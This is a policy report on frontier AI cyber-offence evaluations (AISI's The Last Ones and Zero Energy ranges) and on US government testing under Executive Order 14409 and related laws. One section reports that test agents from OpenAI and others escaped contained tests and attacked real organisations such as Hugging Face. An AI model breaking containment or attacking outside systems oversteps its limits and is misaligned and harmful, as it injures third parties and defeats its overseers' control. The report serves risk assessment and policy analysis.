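UK AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. In the simpler of its two kinds of test, a model must find a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

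Each of these challenges tests one skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, using what it learns on one machine to reach the next. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of its range "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

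A simple calculation shows why a model can do well on separate challenges and still fail a range. If it has the same chance q of completing each step, and the steps are independent, then:

chance of completing all 32 steps = q³²

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish the range only about 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does.

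AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, people or software may notice an intruder and lock it out. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of detection, even a model that never failed a step would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

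Mythos Preview also failed a range called "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network with industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network. A newer version of the model completed this range too in AISI's later tests. The table includes results for Zero Energy, the much harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
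|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as good as the first. But a single success proves that a model can complete the attack.

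### What Senator Warner said about classified systems

In June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described what the NSA had told him about Mythos and classified systems. If a model could break into such systems, that would be more serious than any result on a practice network. But Warner's account is second-hand, so a hearing transcript could establish what he said but not what the NSA found.

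In the Associated Press story on the government's tests, an official makes the narrower claim that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. This is evidence that the model can find real weaknesses in sensitive networks, but not that someone outside the government could have used it to read classified files. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and an outsider would also need a way into classified networks, which are usually kept apart from the internet.

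Neither statement is a test report. To compare the result with AISI's, outsiders would need to know what access the testers gave the model, whether anyone was defending the systems, how many attempts the model made, and whether it broke in or only listed flaws. The NSA has good reason to keep some of this secret, but it could say which of these things happened without naming a system. That would matter for policy because the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" under the 2026 executive order.

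### Test agents that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during tests that were meant to be contained. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

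On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to local police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Some people called it a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

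Other cases followed. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports on Irregular, which tests models for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. It says some of the company's simulated networks were connected to the real internet. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases using basic methods.

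AISI, the British government's tester, had a similar failure. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

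These cases partly address the objection that simulated networks are too easy, because the models reached real organisations' systems. They are weaker evidence of advanced skill, because an agent on the open internet can choose an easy target. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets doesn't have that choice.

The cases matter more for estimates of risk, because the formula for expected harm assumes that someone has decided to attack, and nobody had decided to attack these organisations. Safeguards that block malicious users would not have helped, because testers often turn them off to see what a model can do. Better containment would have helped, such as networks with no route to the internet and monitoring that can stop a run early. A government that requires more testing should also require better containment, or it may cause some of the attacks it is trying to prevent.

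On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, and hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). The pause was meant to give the company time to build more safeguards.

### The same skill for attack and repair

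A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker. This is the main argument for giving defenders early access, and it makes cyberattacks different from biological weapons, where a vaccine may take months or years to develop. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, written on the day of the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) wrote that restricting Mythos in this way sounded necessary.

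Evidence suggests that defenders are using AI to find more flaws. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. These figures reflect AI use in general, so they don't show how much Anthropic's programme contributed.

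Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair:

share of exposure removed = share of flaws found × share of those repaired × share of computers updated

Defenders who find flaws before attackers do can still lose much of that advantage if developers don't repair the flaws or computers don get the updates. In an invented example, suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that a similar model could find for an attacker, developers repair 75% of those, and 60% of the affected computers get the update. Only 36% of the exposure is gone. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 45%, but updating 95% of the computers would raise it to 57%.

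Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that AI also suits attackers better. An attacker can tell at once whether an attack worked, and automated tools are good at tasks with such clear feedback. A defender often can't tell whether a repair worked, and must make it on live systems where a mistake could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so someone has to weigh each action. This argument applies mostly to responding to attacks and changing systems in use, and less to a software company testing a repair before releasing it, which is what the early-access programme was mainly for.

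Attacks in the autumn fit his warning. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. More early access to the best models would have done little to help these victims, who mostly needed to follow existing security advice.

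#### Who should get access first

The argument for giving defenders access first depends on how long their head start lasts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so a company may produce a model that is good at hacking without trying to. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. In 2025 they lagged by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap then narrowed, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict when they will match the more recent jumps.

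There is also a reasonable case for wider restriction. Every organisation with access is another place where an account or a model's findings could leak. Attackers also learn from a published repair that a flaw existed, which can leave people who update slowly worse off for a while. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large companies. A hospital or a small water company benefits when those companies fix shared software, but it can't use the model to check its own systems.

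Restricting a general-purpose model can also take it away from defenders, as happened when the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a less careful developer then released a similar model, the restriction would have delayed defenders without hindering attackers.

The better compromise is probably to restrict the least guarded versions. Most users would get a model that refuses dangerous cyber requests, and vetted defenders would get one that refuses less. Anthropic moved this way in October 2026, when it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, including access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Smaller organisations could apply, but a private company still decided who qualified. The British government has also been exploring frontier models for its own defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study.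 Public bodies could therefore offer some of this help to organisations that can't run such a model themselves.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI rates the cyber abilities of its strongest models "High" or "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, according to OpenAI:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
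- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity capability. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then unreleased, was Critical. It said Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold," according to OODA Loop, which reported that Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

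The rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it doesn't forbid release. Safeguards during development matter because the summer's attacks happened in testing, before any customer was involved. Outsiders can only partly judge the safeguards on which release depends.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but someone who can try repeatedly may still succeed. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts on the older model would almost certainly produce one. Completing an attack also takes much more than one forbidden answer. OpenAI therefore applies stricter limits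 to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them more closely, which could stop someone who keeps trying.

Evidence for the rating is stronger on some points than others. SecurityWeek reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, and found two previously unknown flaws in another test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the success rate on Hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, the most difficult in the test. These results leave some doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems. But Astra needed to meet only one of the two definitions, and AISI's next range was close to a direct test of the other.

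### The Zero Energy range

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is much better protected than The Last Ones. Its earlier ranges contained a route deliberately planted for an attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, explains that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a route nobody had planted. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

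The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, administration and research systems separate. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but not how to do it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%.

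| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

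#### What limits the finding

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system watching for intruders and responding. One built-in protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

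A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside, though it is still good evidence of what they could do once they had that access.

The network was also small and had no real users. AISI notes that most organisations now rely partly on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. A real network could be harder to attack, or it could be easier, since one that has grown for twenty years may contain computers that nobody maintains.

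The tests may also understate what the models can do, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could all improve its results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no figure for uplift.

The low cost makes it hard to take much comfort from the missing defenders:

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

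If active defenders stopped 19 attempts out of 20, an attacker paying $168 each time would spend $3,360 on average for each success. Many criminal groups could afford that. An attacker might not get 20 tries at one company, because failed attempts could alert it, but could try 20 different companies.

#### Whether the result confirms the rating

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the threshold's second definition well, because the models were given a high-level goal, worked out new methods and completed the attack on a hardened network without help. Nobody was defending the network, though, so a sceptic could fairly reply that it was not fully hardened. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether a hardened network must have people responding to attacks. A government that wrote a similar threshold into law would need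 to settle this before a model came close to meeting it.

Time and cost are now the only measures by which the range can show how much more capable the next model is. Results went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate score to serve as a warning. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and it would learn more from a range with active defenders. The NCSC has already told organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of frontier models has changed the risk calculation for all of them.

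## The 2026 US executive order on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a process for testing AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. Developers can let the government examine their strongest models before release, but they don't have to. The government keeps the test, the threshold and the rules for taking part secret, whereas AISI published how its Zero Energy test worked and how each model did.

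### What the order provides

Much of the order deals with cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to form a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Section 3 covers model testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term.

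The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the phrase covers only the choice of threshold, so nobody would be in charge of deciding whether a particular model is above it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists both interpret the order as giving the director that decision too.

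The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

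The section ends by stating that it should not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

This clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only section 3, and the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Those include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue simply because the government had ignored its terms.

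### One imagined model, from first contact to release

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model called Heron. It wants to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 April and to the public on 1 May.

The company contacts the government in February, though the order doesn't name an office to call. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, but the NSA decides whether a model is covered. The NSA has to use the model to run its benchmark, so the company must provide some access before it knows whether Heron is covered. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that developers may be unable to determine this themselves because the criteria are classified. The government shares its assessments "as appropriate", which could mean a full report, a one-word answer or nothing.

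If Heron is below the threshold, the process ends. If it is above, the company can offer the government access from 2 March, 30 days before the partners get it. The company and the government would first have to agree on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and what the government may do with the model. These terms matter because the government would be holding an unreleased hacking tool. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

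Suppose the testers find in March that Heron can break into well-defended networks. The order doesn't specify what happens next. It lists no required safeguards and gives no one the power to extend the 30 days. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center asks what would happen if the testers did not finish in time or disagreed with the company about how to fix a problem. Nothing in the order would stop the company from going ahead on 1 April.

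The partners then use Heron to look for flaws in their own systems. The order sets no length for this stage. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the government as getting access 30 days before public release, but in the order's text the 30 days come before the release to partners. In this example, the public gets Heron 60 days after the government does.

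The company could also skip these steps and release Heron without telling the government, and it would break no rule in the order. The NSA could still buy access like any other customer, test Heron and label it a covered frontier model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. The label itself imposes no restrictions, though a customer or another agency might treat it as a warning.

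### From CAISI's agreements to the NSA's benchmark

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing restrictions on AI developers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the later shift toward caution to models that evaded their guardrails, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the hacking ability of Mythos.

Civilian officials acted first, when CAISI reached agreements in early May 2026 with several large developers to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. PYMNTS reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI oversees, would test the models for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Washington Examiner's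 *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test AI models before release. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the planned executive order appeared to favour the intelligence agencies.

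Trump called off the signing of the order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. That draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. He told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. According to the Brennan Center, media reports gave much of the credit for the cancellation to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, which he said would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

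The final order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the head of the institute that houses CAISI. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported new limits on CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he supports the NSA's involvement but asks the White House to let CAISI publish whatever it can. He cites how CAISI's public reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The letter concerns publication, so it doesn't show that CAISI stopped testing.

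### Government vetting before the framework existed

The administration was influencing releases well before the benchmark was due. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

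The order left OpenAI free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic made refusal unrealistic, because any developer could see what might happen to it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the process "de facto licensing" in comments to Semafor. This reading is plausible, though OpenAI has not said it feared a similar order.

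A formal licensing system would probably have given OpenAI more protection, because it would normally include written criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process OpenAI went through "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting a president make such decisions alone and in secret. A president could, for example, make his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's.

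### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, an official confirmed on 3 August that the tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. On 4 August, the White House briefed companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

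Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that just because the framework was unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. As reported, the definition doesn't make clear what counts as "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk", or how it relates to the NSA's classified threshold, which is also supposed to determine which models are covered.

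The framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order contains no such exception. That seems backwards, because testing before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. One practical argument for the exemption is that many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA. Another is that a small American developer might not have the staff to support a month of government testing.

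The administration also wants American open models to spread. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted to make them the preferred choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption may not last, however. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

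Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller developers out of the preview. They can't easily decide whether to join a programme when only their larger competitors have seen the terms. They also can't know whether they could become trusted partners, with early access to the best models.

### What is known by December 2026

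On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of it. CBS News reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In mid-September, the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. At the end of October, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses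 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is no public record of the NSA designating any model as a covered frontier model, and it is unclear whether the programme is fully running. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models," but he did not name any participating company or say whether one had provided an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean several things, including using a finished product as an ordinary customer.

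The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the NSA hasn't designated any models, because the order doesn't require it to announce a designation. OpenAI rates its own Astra models Critical, so they would be obvious candidates, and if they are below the NSA's threshold, the threshold must be very high.

It is also unclear whether the framework restricts developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. AISI's December results suggest the framework doesn't stop all sharing, because AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's help.

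### Nuclear and biological weapons

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that gave a novice excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The phrase "national security risks" in the August framework could include weapons, but without a published definition nobody outside the process can tell.

Other parts of the government may test for these abilities, with a weaker mandate:

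| Subject | Likely tester | Basis for testing | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | NSA, CISA and the Treasury; also CAISI | Executive Order 14409; CAISI's agreements with companies | No benchmark, threshold or results from the order |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce | CAISI's agreements with companies | A reported ban on publishing CAISI's results |
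| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | Existing legal powers, since NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 order to test | No statement on testing since March |

CAISI is therefore the main US government body that tests models for biological weapons knowledge. Its work depends on agreements that companies can leave, and if the ban Budd described is still in force, the public cannot see the results. Developers and Britain's AISI also run their own tests. There may be no regular government testing for nuclear weapons knowledge.

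Extending the order to biology would take more than naming it in the text, because 30 days is long enough for most cyber tests but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. At the median time of 42.6 hours each, GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs on Zero Energy would have taken about 20 days even if done one after another. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. A 30-day biological test would have to rely on written questions and computer-based work.

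### The case for a voluntary and secret process

Cairncross defends the voluntary approach mainly by arguing that regulation can't keep up with AI. He told a security conference in August that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and would strangle the industry, and he called instead for a "flexible, adaptable structure". Forty-eight hours is an exaggeration, but tests can go out of date quickly. AISI's Zero Energy range became too easy within one generation of models, so a test written into law in the summer could have been useless by December.

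This is a better argument for flexible tests than for voluntary ones. Congress could require developers to take part and let an agency choose the tests and change them as often as necessary.

Cooperation is a stronger reason to keep the process voluntary. Developers know how to get the best performance from their models, and they may share more with a tester that can't block a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI already gets access to leading models without the power to compel it. The institute also worries that officials with that power could hold a model back until its developer made political concessions.

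A company that expects a bad result has the most reason not to take part in testing. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as one of three possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review that is too short. It adds that companies taking part may face probing questions about their training data and model design.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. If the NSA published its questions, they could leak into training data and inflate later scores. Publishing any unpatched flaws that the test used would help attackers. Foreign spies would also learn from detailed results which model was most worth stealing.

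A more modest argument for hiding the threshold is that a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below it. But hiding it also prevents developers from planning ahead, and one might learn only weeks before a launch that its model is covered.

Keeping the rest of the framework secret is hard to defend. A hacker would gain nothing from knowing which office a developer should contact, how the government chooses trusted partners or whether a company can contest a decision. Publishing these rules would also help the administration, because more companies might join.

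### The NSA as author, examiner and user

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. If the threshold were too high, dangerous models would pass unnoticed, and if it were too low, nearly every new model would be covered and the label would mean little. Nobody outside a small group of officials could see either mistake.

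The NSA also has its own uses for these models. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report that the agency has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A designation could therefore give the NSA early access to the kind of model it most wants. The terms of access could allow it to use a model only for testing, but they are secret. Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers may be especially reluctant to submit models to an American spy agency.

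The NSA at least has the expertise. The Brennan Center is more worried about the NSA's partners, CISA and the Treasury. CISA has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office, while the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the broader expertise to lead the work. The order also depends on existing budgets.

#### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a partial remedy in October 2026. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't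 depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be a considerable improvement because specialists outside the NSA could catch technical errors without anyone publishing the test. The process still would not be fully independent, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their other work. They might hesitate to tell it that the whole approach was wrong. They would also have to work to a short schedule, but checking the benchmark once, before the NSA applies it to particular models, would use none of the 30 days.

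Under the same proposal, the Commerce Department's standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then check whether it qualified and, if the government turned it down, ask which criteria it had failed to meet.

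## Laws and bills that say when a model is too dangerous

Unlike the NSA, which keeps its threshold for a covered frontier model secret, legislators have to publish theirs. Since 2023 they have mostly used three kinds of trigger: the amount of computing power used to train a model, the amount of harm it could cause, and the kind of help it can give. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have such laws in force, and New York's is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Congress has several bills but has passed none. None of these laws or bills makes a developer wait for the government to find a model safe before releasing it.

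### Two early attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could do. The definition covered large, general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, which is close to the idea of uplift. A model with such an ability met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep people from using it.

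There was no agreed test for this, so the order also set a provisional rule based on computing power. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 if the training data was mostly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

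California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut the model down, and would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

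### California, New York and the European Union

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

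The law does not ban the release of a model that poses such a risk. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Companies had written such policies voluntarily, but California's attorney general can now enforce them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

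The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply and names four risks they must always examine: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

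The code requires each developer to define its own measurable tiers of risk, state which are acceptable, and not proceed if a model falls outside the acceptable tiers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' own thresholds were often too vague for outsiders to check. The code will fix this only if the Commission rejects vague thresholds.

### The bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and weights if the department asked. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

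However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, do badly and still release the model immediately. The programme is meant to collect evidence for Congress, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The testing would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ATOMIC Act would set up a similar programme for nuclear risks alone.

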